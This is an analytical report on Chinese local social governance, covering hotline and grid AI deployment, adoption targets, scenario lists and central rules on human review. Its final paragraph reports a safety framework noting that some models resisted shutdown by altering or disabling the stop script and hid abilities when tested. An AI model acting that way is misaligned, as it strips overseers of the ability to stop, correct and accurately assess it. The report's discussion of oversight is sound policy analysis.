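# AI in Chinese local social governance: expanding its use while keeping officials in control

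## Local government, social governance and the meanings of control

Social governance (社会治理) is the official Chinese term for keeping order and providing services in communities. It covers complaints, inspections, dispute prevention and public security, and local governments do most of the work. The central government wants them to use artificial intelligence (AI) for more of this work. Its broadest order to do so is AI Plus (人工智能+), a national programme that the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. Central authorities also tell local governments to keep AI under human control, meaning that a person can understand, check, change or stop what a system does and is responsible for the result.

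### Levels of government and cadre evaluation

China is a unitary state, so local governments get their authority from Beijing. According to Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024), the mainland has 31 province-level units, 333 prefecture-level units (most of them cities), 2,852 counties and urban districts, and 39,862 townships and streets. The province-level units include four cities, Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. A street (街道) is the urban counterpart of a township. About 600,000 villages and residential communities are below this level, and their committees help the townships and streets with their work.

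At each level, a Communist Party committee has authority over the government. In a province, the Party standing committee, usually 11 to 13 people under a Party secretary, interprets directives from the centre and decides policy. The governor, who is also a deputy Party secretary, must carry it out. The Party's Central Organization Department vets the most senior provincial officials, and the provincial committee decides appointments below them. The arrangement is roughly the same down to the districts and streets.

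Under the cadre evaluation system, higher levels of government score local officials ("cadres") and decide whether to promote them. Lin and Wang, in *Urban management in authoritarian China*, argue that officials regard social stability as the main indicator and put it ahead of other work. Their evidence comes mostly from Hangzhou, and they interviewed only ten grassroots officials and three scholars. One of their examples is Hangzhou's "city brain", a platform that pools and analyses municipal data, which was the first in China when the city built it in 2016. The city's annual appraisals took into account how much data each of 101 departments and localities had uploaded to the platform. The head of a unit that uploaded too little faced severe criticism from the mayor and a lower chance of promotion.

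The prospect of promotion does not motivate everyone in local government. Many local officials drop out of the competition for promotion early in their careers, according to The Diplomat's *Who Works in China's Local Governments* (2025), and many townships employ more contract workers than officials with permanent posts. The contract workers do similar tasks, often stay in one position for their whole career, and come to know the place better than the officials who rotate through it. The person who reads an AI system's output in such an office may have little to gain from a promotion score.

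### What social governance covers

*Policy Connotations and Content System of Social Governance in China* (Liu, 2018) dates the term "social governance" to 2013, when a plenary session of the Party's Central Committee first used it in a resolution in place of "social management". The older term was already broad. *China's New Initiatives in "Social Management"* (Shan, 2013) listed police work, stability, food safety, social security, community services, workplace safety and social organisations under it. The older term was also closely linked to public order. Dui Hua, a human rights group, noted that the Party had replaced "public order management" with "social management" in the name of its main stability body.

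Liu, writing for the State Council's own research centre, describes social governance as led by the Party committee, with the government taking responsibility. Residents and private organisations may take part, but Liu rejects the idea that "governance" means the state shares power with them. Social governance still combines service and control, as it did under its earlier name, and Human Rights Watch (2017) defines the term by both. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, emphasised control after the Party congress of 2022. Yu and Creemers, in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, summarise Chen's three objectives as political security, social stability and public safety, the last of which includes crime and workplace accidents.

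In July 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council issued joint guidelines on social work. People's Daily's *China unveils guidelines to strengthen social work* (2026) reports that they call for wider use of the "Fengqiao Experience", named after a town in Zhejiang that became a model in the 1960s for settling disputes on the spot instead of passing them to higher authorities. The Party's commission for political and legal affairs, which oversees the police and courts, is standardising "comprehensive governance centres" for complaints and disputes. Its target date is 2026, according to Xinhua's *China eyes one-stop service platform for public complaints* (2025).

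### Grid workers and the 12345 hotline

Two institutions supply most of the information on which social governance runs, and both are natural places to put AI.

The first is the grid, which began in 2003 when some cities divided their territory into small cells to keep track of street furniture and other public fixtures. *网格化与基层社会治理* (Zhu and Cui, 2025), a study of grids and grassroots governance, describes how the method then spread to nearly all urban and rural communities. Each cell has a grid worker. In Nantong, a cell holds 300 to 500 households, or about 1,500 people, under *城乡社区网格员工作基本要求* (2024), a local standard for the job from the Nantong Administration for Market Regulation. The worker patrols for at least two hours every working day, records data on people, places and organisations, and looks for disputes and fire risks. The worker also visits released prisoners, people with severe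 mental illness and old people living alone. Supervisors score the worker on patrols, data collection and residents' satisfaction, and the score counts towards rewards and promotion.

Grid workers collect and report information but do not punish people. A draft city ordinance on grids that Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in November would bar the city from giving them powers that belong by law to administrative agencies, such as issuing permits, imposing penalties or using coercive measures. Their reports become tickets on a city platform, which routes each one to a department with a deadline.

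Residents can start a ticket themselves by calling 12345, the municipal line for non-emergency requests and complaints. The General Office of the State Council told cities to merge their many separate service numbers into 12345 by the end of 2021 and to staff the line around the clock, in its guidance on local service hotlines, *国务院办公厅关于进一步优化地方政务服务便民热线的指导意见* (2020). The scholar Ma Liang told China City News (2026) that the merged line is almost the general entrance for a city's requests.

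Beijing's hotline handled about 25 million requests in 2025 and 180 million over seven years, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告* (2026), the annual hotline report from the Beijing Municipal Administration of Government Services and Data Management, lists market regulation, labour and social security, traffic and housing among its ten main categories. Shanghai spent about 231 million yuan on running its hotline in 2025, according to *财政项目支出绩效自评表*, a budget self-assessment by the Shanghai Municipal Office for Letters and Calls. The office gave itself full marks for connecting 98% of calls against a target of 95%.

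The departments that have to resolve requests are also scored. The Beijing municipal government (2025) evaluates Party committees and governments on their rates of response, resolution and satisfaction. CGTN, citing the city government, reports a resolution rate of 97.3% and a satisfaction rate of 97.7%. Officials have a direct interest in these figures, which is a reason to read them with some care.

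### How a central instruction travels

Only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can pass a law in the strict sense. The Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires such a law for certain matters, including crimes, penalties that restrict personal freedom, and the system of community-level self-governance. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) ranks laws below the constitution and above the State Council's administrative regulations, with local regulations and ministries' rules at the bottom.

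Instructions to local offices often come as "opinions" and "notices" from the State Council and its General Office, which belong to a class called normative documents (规范性文件). According to the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014), an administrative regulation comes with an order signed by the premier, and a document without such an order should not have the force of law. The General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于进一步规范和提升12345热线服务的意见* (2025), a set of opinions on improving the 12345 hotline, has no such order. But it went to every provincial government and every ministry, and no governor could safely treat it as optional. Its authority over local officials comes from the hierarchy and from the superiors who decide their careers.

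Instructions tend to become more detailed as they pass down through levels of government. In its 2025 opinions, the General Office called for calls to be answered efficiently and warned against unrealistic targets and the one-sided pursuit of rankings. Five months later, the Henan provincial government's *关于进一步规范和提升12345政务服务便民热线服务的通知* (2025), a draft notice to its cities for carrying out those opinions, added a connection rate of at least 95% for calls and a response rate of 100% for online requests. Neither figure appears in the central text. Reasonable service standards may need figures like these, but evaluators can also use them for scoring.

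Wording can also change when local governments apply guidance. The 2020 guidance set the goal of round-the-clock service by human staff. The General Office of the Chongqing Municipal Government promised "human and intelligent" online service at all hours in its interim measures, *重庆市12345政务服务便民热线运行管理暂行办法* (2021), which cite that guidance as their basis.

A ministry's guideline carries less weight with a province than a State Council opinion does, because a provincial governor holds the same rank as a minister. The ministry mainly steers the matching departments at lower levels, such as housing bureaus or police. Technical frameworks and standards are weaker still. They set out terms, methods and recommended measures, and many are voluntary. The "/T" in the number of Nantong's grid standard, for example, marks it as recommended. Ministries help to write such texts. The Ministry of Housing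 and Urban-Rural Development's *住房城乡建设部办公厅关于国家标准《城市运行管理服务平台 第1部分:网格(修订征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) opened a draft national standard for city grids to comment. A voluntary standard becomes binding when a city writes it into a tender, a contract or a score sheet.

A document's legal force can therefore differ from its practical force. Zhengzhou's grid ordinance, if the city's legislature adopts it, will be a local regulation with the force of law, which the State Council's hotline opinions lack. The draft strongly promotes AI. It calls for an "agent city" that can sense, think, act and evolve by itself, and lists safety inspection, public-security warnings and law enforcement among the uses. Late tickets count in departments' annual assessments, and the platform forwards overdue or falsely closed ones to the Party's discipline inspectors. The draft mentions "human-machine collaboration" only once,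 as a general aim, and no article requires an official to check an AI output before it takes effect.

### What "controllable" can mean

The word "controllable" (可控) appears throughout Chinese AI policy, and its meaning depends on context. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Two other meanings concern the relationship between people and machines.

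Political control is control over what people can read and write. Before chatbots, according to Shan's account of social management, the authorities censored sensitive information online and became more skilful at guiding public opinion. For AI, political control means that a model must not produce text the Party forbids.

Cybersecurity deals with threats from outsiders. The Zhengzhou draft has two articles on it, which provide for graded access to data, penetration tests, and defences against attacks that cripple the system, alter its content or steal from it.

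Domestic supply is about who makes the technology. The Shanghai municipal government's tender for software to transcribe hotline calls, *2026年上海12345市民服务热线语音转文本技术支撑服务项目*, requires "XC" compatibility. XC stands for *xinchuang* (信创), the state's drive to replace foreign hardware and software with Chinese products.

The main subject here is another kind of control, an official's authority over a system's output. Suppose a resident rings 12345 about night-time noise from a building site. Software transcribes the call, fills in the ticket and proposes a department. The operator has control if he or she can check the ticket against the call, correct it and send it elsewhere, and is answerable for the result. A transcription system could be secure, Chinese-made and politically safe, and still leave the operator no time to notice a wrong address. In the 2025 hotline opinions, the General Office lists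 automatic form-filling among the uses that cities should explore and describes the purpose as better "assistance", but it does not name anyone who must check the form.

The remaining meaning of control is preventing an AI system from escaping human control altogether. Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" (失控) over AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. Arcesati thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders share the international AI safety community's worries about this.

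Giving officials authority over AI is in some tension with one of the reasons for adopting it. Yu and Creemers observe that automation may reduce local officials' discretion, and with it corruption, by taking decisions away from them or exposing them to more scrutiny. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, finds a related belief among Chinese elites that algorithms, unlike people, are scientific and impartial. A rule that an official must be able to overrule the machine restores some of the discretion that automation may remove.

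### Two instructions in one office

A street office or hotline centre thus receives instructions both to use more AI and to keep people in charge of it. Which instruction shapes what officials do, and why?

The common claim that local governments put expanding AI use ahead of keeping officials in control is best treated as a hypothesis. The reasoning is that superiors can count new systems and journalists can report on them, while careful checks of the systems' output take time and are hard for superiors to see. The Zhengzhou draft fits this account because it lists many uses of AI and does not mention review, but it is one draft from one city, and other rules or office routine may include duties to review. The General Office's warning about rankings also shows that the centre does not simply reward whatever local officials can count. The claim would be weakened if officials regularly corrected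 or rejected the systems' output, if evaluators gave them credit for doing so, or if law, lack of money or public complaints held back deployment.

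## How central orders to expand AI become local targets

The instruction to use more AI reaches local offices through a chain of documents. The State Council issues an opinion, and provinces and cities turn it into their own plans. Departments then propose application scenarios, which are specific government tasks suitable for AI, and the city publishes a list of them, naming the responsible department and a contact person for each. Some cities also pay the developers of the AI products and ask the departments to report how well the products work.

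### The State Council's opinions

The process starts with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the set of opinions that defines AI Plus and covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

The governance chapter covers social governance, security and the environment. Under social governance, the State Council tells cities to upgrade municipal infrastructure, bring AI products to rural areas and run "AI social experiments". It wants government services that identify what people need, plan for it and use AI to handle the paperwork from start to finish. Under security, it calls for more AI in workplace-safety supervision, disaster prevention, early warning of threats to public security, and policing. It also expects better regulatory enforcement, command and decision-making.

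The governance chapter says governments should advance AI in government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. Its passage on public security has no such caution, although a false police warning can do a person more harm than a badly completed form. A later chapter calls for safeguards against opaque models, hallucinations (plausible but false output) and algorithmic bias, and for different levels of management for different risks. But the governance chapter does not make anyone responsible for checking what an AI system produces. Central authorities took up that subject in guidelines for government AI models in October 2025 and for AI agents in May 2026.

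Expansion has numerical targets that a governor can copy into a provincial plan, whereas "steady" has none. The adoption rate of "new generation" smart terminals and agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals, as the State Council describes them, include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearable devices. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

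The State Council also asks for incentives to open up application scenarios, evaluations of how open they are, and "fault tolerance", meaning some leniency when a trial fails. This leniency encourages offices to experiment, and it could also make early failures less embarrassing to report, which would help anyone trying to find where the systems go wrong. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates the programme. Local governments are to adapt it to their own conditions, and officials are to promote the best results as models.

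### The Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, raises the programme's political rank. The CCP Central Committee first issued a proposal, *Drawing Up the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* (2025), which the National People's Congress then had to develop into a more detailed outline. China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the Congress adopted the plan on 12 March 2026 and describes the plan as the binding guide for the period.

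In the Party's proposal, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the Central Committee calls for fully implementing AI Plus and combining AI with industry, culture, people's livelihoods and social governance. It also calls for stronger governance of AI itself through laws, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. The draft outline, which Wallstreetcn (2026) quoted on 5 March, kept the instruction on social governance almost unchanged. That instruction contains no number and does not define what combining AI with social governance would involve in a street office.

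*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, the Chinese text of the adopted plan, places its chapter on improving the social governance system in the part on national security, directly after a chapter on public safety. Livelihoods have a separate part. The plan therefore groups social governance with security, even though much of local officials' daily work in this area is answering complaints about noise and rubbish.

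### Chongqing's adoption rate

Chongqing, in the inland southwest, made a central target more demanding when it adopted it locally. In December 2025 the General Office of the Chongqing Municipal Government issued *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, an action plan for carrying out the State Council's opinions. The plan brought the 70% target forward by a year, to 2026, and set a target of 80% for 2027.

In July 2026, the Chongqing municipal government published a longer plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). It covers the whole five-year period and has a single adoption target, for 2030, which matches the national figure.

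| Deadline | State Council, August 2025 | Chongqing, December 2025 | Chongqing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | Over 70% | None |
| 2027 | Over 70% | Over 80% | None |
| 2030 | Over 90% | None | Over 90% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. Each text refers to terminals and agents together, and the Chongqing plans add 等 ("and so on"), which leaves the category open. None of them gives a denominator. Chongqing could pass 70% without any government office changing how it works if the rate means the share of new phones with AI functions, but 70% would be very demanding if it means the share of government offices that use an agent. The State Council's opinions and the July plan don't define the rate. The December plan may define it in one of the passages that the General Office cut before publication.

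Chinese planners have defined such rates for 5G mobile networks. *5G 应用发展主要指标*, an annex of targets, has a column defining each indicator. The adoption rate for individuals is the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population, with a target of 40%. The rate for industry is the share of large industrial firms that use 5G in production or business operations, and the annex specifies whose definition of a large firm applies.

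The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reports that several ministries had launched national standards that define the intelligence of AI terminals, sort it into grades and describe how to test it. Such standards can determine whether a particular phone qualifies as an AI terminal, but not how many people, firms or offices need to have one. Chongqing had already set its 70% target when the standards appeared.

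The July plan suggests that the city had no usable measurement of the adoption rate less than six months before the deadline for reaching 70%. Its table of 13 indicators gives 2025 figures for AI companies (392), high-quality datasets (85) and "comprehensive scenarios" (30), but has only a dash for the adoption rate. The Chongqing municipal government promises to set up monitoring of key AI indicators in line with national arrangements, so it may be waiting for Beijing to supply a method.

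A city can easily bring forward a target that has no definition, because nobody can show that the city has missed it. For the same reason, the target is unlikely to change much in a particular office. Chongqing's accelerated schedule is good evidence that the city wanted to look ambitious, but weaker evidence that it deployed AI any faster. The July plan also classes the adoption rate as "expected", a weaker category than "binding", and a note under the table describes the indicators as guidance and policy reference.

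Only two of the 13 indicators are binding, and both come under the heading "secure and controllable". Illegal information may make up no more than 5% of training data, and at least 90% of model-generated content must pass an overall compliance standard. These requirements are closer to political control and content regulation than to an official's authority over a decision.

The July plan does include measures that could strengthen human control. The city intends to improve its rules on liability, restrict entry for high-risk scenarios, explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, and build an emergency cut-off with "one-click" control into its cybersecurity system. The table gives no number or deadline for any of these measures.

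Henan province added a connection rate to the central hotline opinions. This rate is easier to check than Chongqing's adoption rate, which has no comparable records yet, because a hotline centre can calculate it from its own call records.

### From a percentage to a list of tasks

Chongqing turns its plans into work for particular offices by assigning tasks to them. In the December plan, the General Office names the departments responsible for each group of tasks. The city management bureau, the planning bureau and the Party's social work department share a group that includes AI for grassroots disputes and city patrols. The police, the emergency management bureau and the cyberspace office handle one that includes facial recognition, fraud prevention and security at major events. The executive vice-mayor convenes the coordinating body, and the city's development and reform commission runs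 its office, just as the national commission coordinates the programme from Beijing.

The State Council's caution is harder to find at this level. The published December plan lists "secure and controllable" among its general principles, but its governance section does not repeat the request for steady and orderly progress in government affairs. A separate security section assigns the cyberspace office and the big data bureau to promote test platforms, safety standards and graded management for models and agents. Those duties concern the technology, and no department has to ensure that staff check its output.

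Chongqing also plans to collect, select and publish scenarios regularly, then pick out and publicize those that work well and encourage their wider use. State-owned companies have a further incentive to invest in AI, because the part of that investment that counts as research spending is treated as profit in their performance assessments.

Scenarios are much easier to count than adoption. The July plan raises the number of comprehensive scenarios from 30 in 2025 to a cumulative 200 in 2030. Its examples for public order include handling petitions, resolving disputes, testing evidence, automatic patrols for unusual events and risk analysis of "key persons", people the authorities watch closely. Once a department reports that one of these has gone live, the city can add it to the total, whether staff review every warning or none.

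### What a scenario list contains

Shenzhen, in Guangdong province, has published lists that describe such scenarios in detail. One of them, the municipal government's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, has 50 government scenarios. Each entry gives the department, the scenario's name, a description, and the name and telephone number of a contact for companies that want to build the product. The list does not assign responsibility for the system's errors, and the contact is not necessarily responsible for them.

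The entries come from across the government. The police want an assistant that fills in forms for operators on the 110 emergency line. The city's data administration wants software to tag residents' complaints by subject. The urban management bureau wants to assess streets with images from patrol cars, fixed cameras, drones and delivery vehicles, and use the results to supervise the districts. Nearly every entry ends by explaining how other departments or cities could copy the product.

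Some of these entries have targets for accuracy, satisfaction or speed. Software that recognises vehicles from toll-system data should be right 92% of the time, and a job service for veterans should satisfy at least 90% of its users. An environmental assistant should cut the time needed to judge whether a site suits a project from two or three days to two hours.

*“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, another list, from the Shenzhen municipal government, has more numerical targets. It covers 50 government scenarios and 50 from state-owned companies. A general assistant for government services should answer correctly more than 90% of the time and receive good ratings from more than 90% of users. Software that drafts penalty decisions for street-level enforcement officers should start at 70% accuracy and later reach at least 90%. The entry does not define accuracy, but if it means the share of correct drafts,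 officers would have to catch and fix about three in ten drafts at the start, and the justice bureau set no target for how many they catch.

The list also includes building-site noise. The environment bureau wants a system that identifies illegal noise with over 85% accuracy, gathers evidence, writes a report and sends it to enforcement officers. The system should also support remote orders to stop work. The description leaves open whether an officer must confirm the violation before such an order goes out.

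Several targets would reduce human involvement. The traffic police want to automate at least 80% of the process for handling incidents and have fewer than 15% of callers ask for a human. Few such requests may mean that the software answers well, or that callers cannot easily find how to ask. In civil-service and other personnel examinations, software that detects suspicious behaviour is meant to halve the cost of manual review.

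For medical insurance, software would run through the data at night and staff would approve the results during the day, which should raise the number of cases they verify from 20 to 40 a day. Staff may be able to work faster without checking less well if the software prepares the cases properly. But the bureau proposes to measure how many cases staff get through, and the list has no figure for the errors they find.

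The housing bureau comes closest to a commitment on human review. Its AI system for examining building designs had covered 377 projects by October 2024, and the bureau plans to improve how people confirm the system's findings, but it sets no numerical target for this. No government scenario in the two lists sets a minimum share of outputs that an official must check.

Some targets could indirectly encourage careful review. The market regulator wants to lose at least 31% fewer administrative reviews and lawsuits, and to eliminate cases with unlawful procedures. Both goals will be harder to meet if a department approves its software's mistakes. A district court in Shenzhen wants to record every step of its AI-assisted enforcement of judgments, which would make it easier to find out later who approved what.

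In other entries, AI checks people's work. The examination authority wants AI to inspect all marking and to assess and correct about 200 expert markers. The Party's political and legal affairs commission in Longhua district plans to use AI to check documents from nearly 2,000 criminal cases a year. These systems may well catch human errors, and the entries show that Shenzhen's departments can set numerical targets for checking work when they want to.

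### Subsidies and reported results

Shenzhen offers money to developers who respond to its published scenarios. The Shenzhen data administration's guide for applicants to its fund for government AI products, *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), sets three grades of award, worth up to 5 million, 3 million and 1 million yuan, and limits each applicant to 10 million yuan a year.

The product must address a scenario that the administration published between 30 October 2024 and 30 October 2025, and a department must already be using it. Products that the government has commissioned or bought do not qualify. The fund therefore rewards companies for building systems at their own risk, and departments may get working software without paying for its development. That would make it easier for departments to try AI, especially those with small budgets.

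Applicants for an award receive a score for practicality, innovation and how easily others could copy the product. The Shenzhen data administration also requires performance and security tests by qualified outside bodies, and the process includes expert review and an audit. If a product raises issues of research ethics or security, the applicant must explain its safeguards. These are real checks on quality, and a company cannot receive an award for a demonstration that no department uses.

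The department that asked for the product must also write a report with its official stamp, which turns the published scenario into a reported result. The report should cover the problem the product solves, how well it fits the request, who uses it, what effect it has and how satisfied users are. Because the department requested the product, it has some reason to judge it generously. The guide does not require the department to report how often staff correct the system or what happens when they disagree with it. Outside testers can measure a product's performance before an award, but they are poorly placed to see whether busy clerks read its output six months later.

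### The new AI bureaus

Some local governments have gone further and created departments for AI. Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, set up an AI bureau in September 2025, according to Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*. The city of Zhuhai and Guangzhou's Haizhu district, both in Guangdong province, followed in December.

These bureaus work mainly on industrial development. Wenzhou's bureau writes and carries out the city's AI plans and coordinates infrastructure for computing power, data and algorithms. Zhuhai's bureau works with companies, opens up scenarios for using AI and plans policies to support AI across all sectors. The Haizhu bureau must attract and develop AI companies in a district that already has nearly 8,000 of them. Its planned scenarios are in fashion design, low-altitude aviation and connected vehicles, which have little to do with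 complaints or disputes.

Such a bureau gives AI expansion a permanent staff whose success depends on companies, projects and scenarios. It could also develop the expertise to question a supplier's claims, which a street office usually lacks. Qiu Weiming of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association told Xinhua that the bureaus would help address safety, ethics and privacy. Qiu does not work for any of them, and the duties Xinhua lists for the three bureaus do not include supervising how other departments use AI, though a short news report may omit some of their functions. In Chongqing, the development and reform commission has the coordinating role, while the cyberspace office and the big data bureau handle security.

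## What the centre requires on human control

The State Council did not specify in its AI Plus opinions who must check an AI system's output in a government office. The central government's most direct answer is in the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models in the Government Sector* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued in October with the National Development and Reform Commission. The guidelines cover large models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which developers train on vast amounts of text and other data. The two agencies want these models to help officials without taking over from them, but leave much of what counts as help open to interpretation.

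### Assistance and review in the October 2025 guidelines

The agencies describe the guidelines as a "basic reference" for departments at every level and let each department choose which uses to try. The guidelines list 13 uses, three of them under social governance. In patrols, models analyse images and readings from drones, cameras and sensors to help staff monitor roads, bridges, gas pipes and other infrastructure. The system should detect risks automatically, issue alerts and recommend a response. In law enforcement, a model helps officers record a case, find the relevant law and look up similar cases, then recommends how to handle the case. The third use is predicting market risks.

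Sorting tickets, a large part of a 12345 hotline's work, comes under office activities. In this category, a model classifies incoming calls, documents and work orders, ranks them by priority and helps to route them. The agencies use both "assisted distribution" and "intelligent order dispatching", so a hotline centre could conclude either that an operator confirms each ticket or that the software sends it.

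The rule of supportive positioning (辅助型定位) is one clause in a passage on management, which requires departments to define how and where they use large models and to keep the models in a supportive role. The agencies do not define that role further, but their examples suggest that the model makes a recommendation and an official then decides. On a fair reading, the rule bars a model from issuing a fine by itself. It does not specify what the official must do before agreeing with the model, so an officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds is still formally the one making the decision.

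For services to the public and to businesses, such as answering questions and helping with applications, the agencies also require departments to strictly enforce content review. Departments can choose a method that suits the task and the technology they have. The agencies name manual review, real-time risk control of the generated content, and cross-checking by several models. Because manual review is optional, a department can comply without anyone reading an answer before it reaches the resident.

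A resident might ask a city's chatbot how late a building site may make noise. One model drafts an answer, a filter checks it for forbidden content, and another model compares it with the city's rules before the reply goes out. This is sensible for a simple question at two in the morning, when a human reviewer would be slow or unavailable. It works less well if both models rely on the same outdated rules, because the second may then miss the first one's error.

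For paperwork, the functions listed in the guidelines include filling in forms and helping staff review applications. A wrong decision on a benefit can do more harm than a wrong answer about noise, but the guidelines apply the same flexible requirement to both kinds of service. A careful department could cite the nature of the task to justify having staff check every benefit application, while one short of staff could cite its technical capabilities to justify relying on a second model.

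The passage on content review does not mention patrols or law enforcement, where the output goes to officials. The main safeguard in those areas is the positioning of AI as a support tool. Departments also have general duties to test models before launch, monitor their accuracy, display warnings about their limitations, and keep logs and audit them regularly. The agencies do not specify what the logs should record. If the logs kept each draft beside the official's final version, an auditor could see how often staff changed anything.

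They also tell departments to clarify the safety and security duties of everyone involved in data processing, training and use. The rule in Shenzhen's Futian district goes further and makes a named official, called the guardian, answer for each system's errors.

The agencies are more specific about secrecy and political control. For general uses such as drafting documents, departments should adopt only models that developers have filed with the cyberspace authorities. Staff must keep state secrets out of unclassified models, and departments should draw on the news media's experience in content review to vet training data. An inspector can quickly check whether a developer has filed a model, but would need much longer to find out whether officials think for themselves about its recommendations.

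### Final authority over agents

The October guidelines also encourage departments to explore AI agents, which is awkward given AI's supporting role, since the appeal of an agent is that it acts. *政务智能体发展研究报告*, a December 2025 report on government agents from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University, lists independent decision-making among their defining features. An office that adopts such an agent needs to know which of its decisions still belong to staff.

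Central agencies addressed human control in May 2026, when the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines set out 19 typical uses, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Five of these come under social governance in the full translation published in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026): government services, the courts, public safety, urban governance and public tendering.

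The agencies describe agents as assisting in some of these uses but not in others. Agents for administrative approvals and for the courts are to provide "assisted" approval and judicial assistance. For public safety, the agencies want agents to recognise abnormal behaviour, warn of threats, dispatch rescuers and improve "dynamic prevention and response", but do not say that the agents assist anyone. In tendering, they want intelligent management of the process from start to finish. The general clauses on control still apply to all five uses.

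The most important of those clauses distinguishes decisions that only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take by itself. Even when an agent acts autonomously, the user must keep the right to know and the final say, and the agent must not exceed what the user has authorised. Geopolitechs compares this to the European debate about "meaningful human control".

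The agencies call for clear boundaries between these kinds of decision but do not specify which government tasks belong to which kind. A city could let an agent route complaints by itself and require authorisation only to close them, while another could reasonably require it only for routing.

It is also unclear who the user is. In a government office, the user could be the clerk who runs the agent or the department that owns it. For an enquiry service, it could be the resident. Suppose a district's agent closes a complaint about night-time noise because it has matched the building site to a valid permit. The resident who complained is not the agent's user in any ordinary sense, so the clause gives them no right to reopen the case. Any right to contest an automated decision has to come from other laws.

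An official can exercise final authority before an agent acts, while it is acting or afterwards. Correcting a misdirected ticket afterwards may be enough, because another department can pick it up the next morning. Later correction is a poor remedy for a mistaken order to stop work, because the order has already cost the builder money by the time an official cancels it. The clause on decision authority does not require advance approval in either case.

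Under other clauses, developers should create tools to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and the agencies want to explore ways to make agents' actions traceable in key uses. In sensitive sectors, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves.

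Geopolitechs expects agents for government approvals and public security to face the stricter treatment. This seems likely for public security, where the agencies also support mandatory standards. An agent that sorts complaints is harder to classify, because it resembles ordinary office software but affects how soon a resident gets help. Even the stricter treatment would mainly involve examining the product. A test can show that an agent stops on command, but its operators also need enough time to notice when to stop it.

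The agent guidelines are also meant to expand the use of AI. In a published question-and-answer session, an official of the cyberspace regulator described them as a concrete step in carrying out AI Plus and repeated the 70% adoption target for 2027. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, also sees them as a push towards that target, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of an analysis by the business magazine Caixin. Wang says the guidelines give governments and state-owned companies rules for pilots, testing and wider use.

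Wang's reading suggests that the two central instructions may not fully compete. An official who can point to rules may be more willing to deploy an agent than one who would have to answer alone for a failure. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The agencies also plan a set of indicators for evaluating agents, with "agent development" as the stated subject. These could include how often people intervene, but the agencies have not promised this.

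### Xi's speech and the Party journal

Speaking in person at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and stressed that it must always remain under human control (Qi, 2026, *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance*). In the same observation, he urged all sides to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI or placing one country's security above that of others. The other three observations concerned open cooperation on innovation, the diversity of civilisations, and global governance with an important role for the United Nations.

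Xi addressed most of this to other governments, and Qi's summary contains nothing about how officials in China should use AI in their own offices. The speech still raised the subject's political standing. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati calls it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In January, he had given a similar warning to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, but about future technologies in general.

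The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay that may be more relevant to local government. Arcesati suggests that, if the essay is taken at face value, the Party is moving towards a wider definition of human control, which would include preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power. Arcesati contrasts this with Western debates, which focus more on existential risks from superintelligence.

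That wider definition would be hard to meet in a street office. A clerk there might be free to reject any recommendation but, after two years of approving them, no longer know the rules well enough to spot a bad one. The clerk would still have final authority as the agent guidelines define it, and the software would still play a supportive role, but the clerk would have largely stopped exercising independent judgment. An essay in a Party journal does not oblige a department to act on this, although an official who wants stronger review may quote it.

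### Framework 3.0 and approval of high-risk operations

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the next central text appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan. It was the third annual version of a framework by TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body and describes the second version as a comprehensive account of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

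TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names promoting innovation as the first priority. It also adopts the principle that AI must always remain under human control, in much the same words Xi used in July. It describes a wide range of risks. It notes that some models have refused to stop when ordered to shut down and have altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them, while others have hidden their abilities after discovering that they were being tested.

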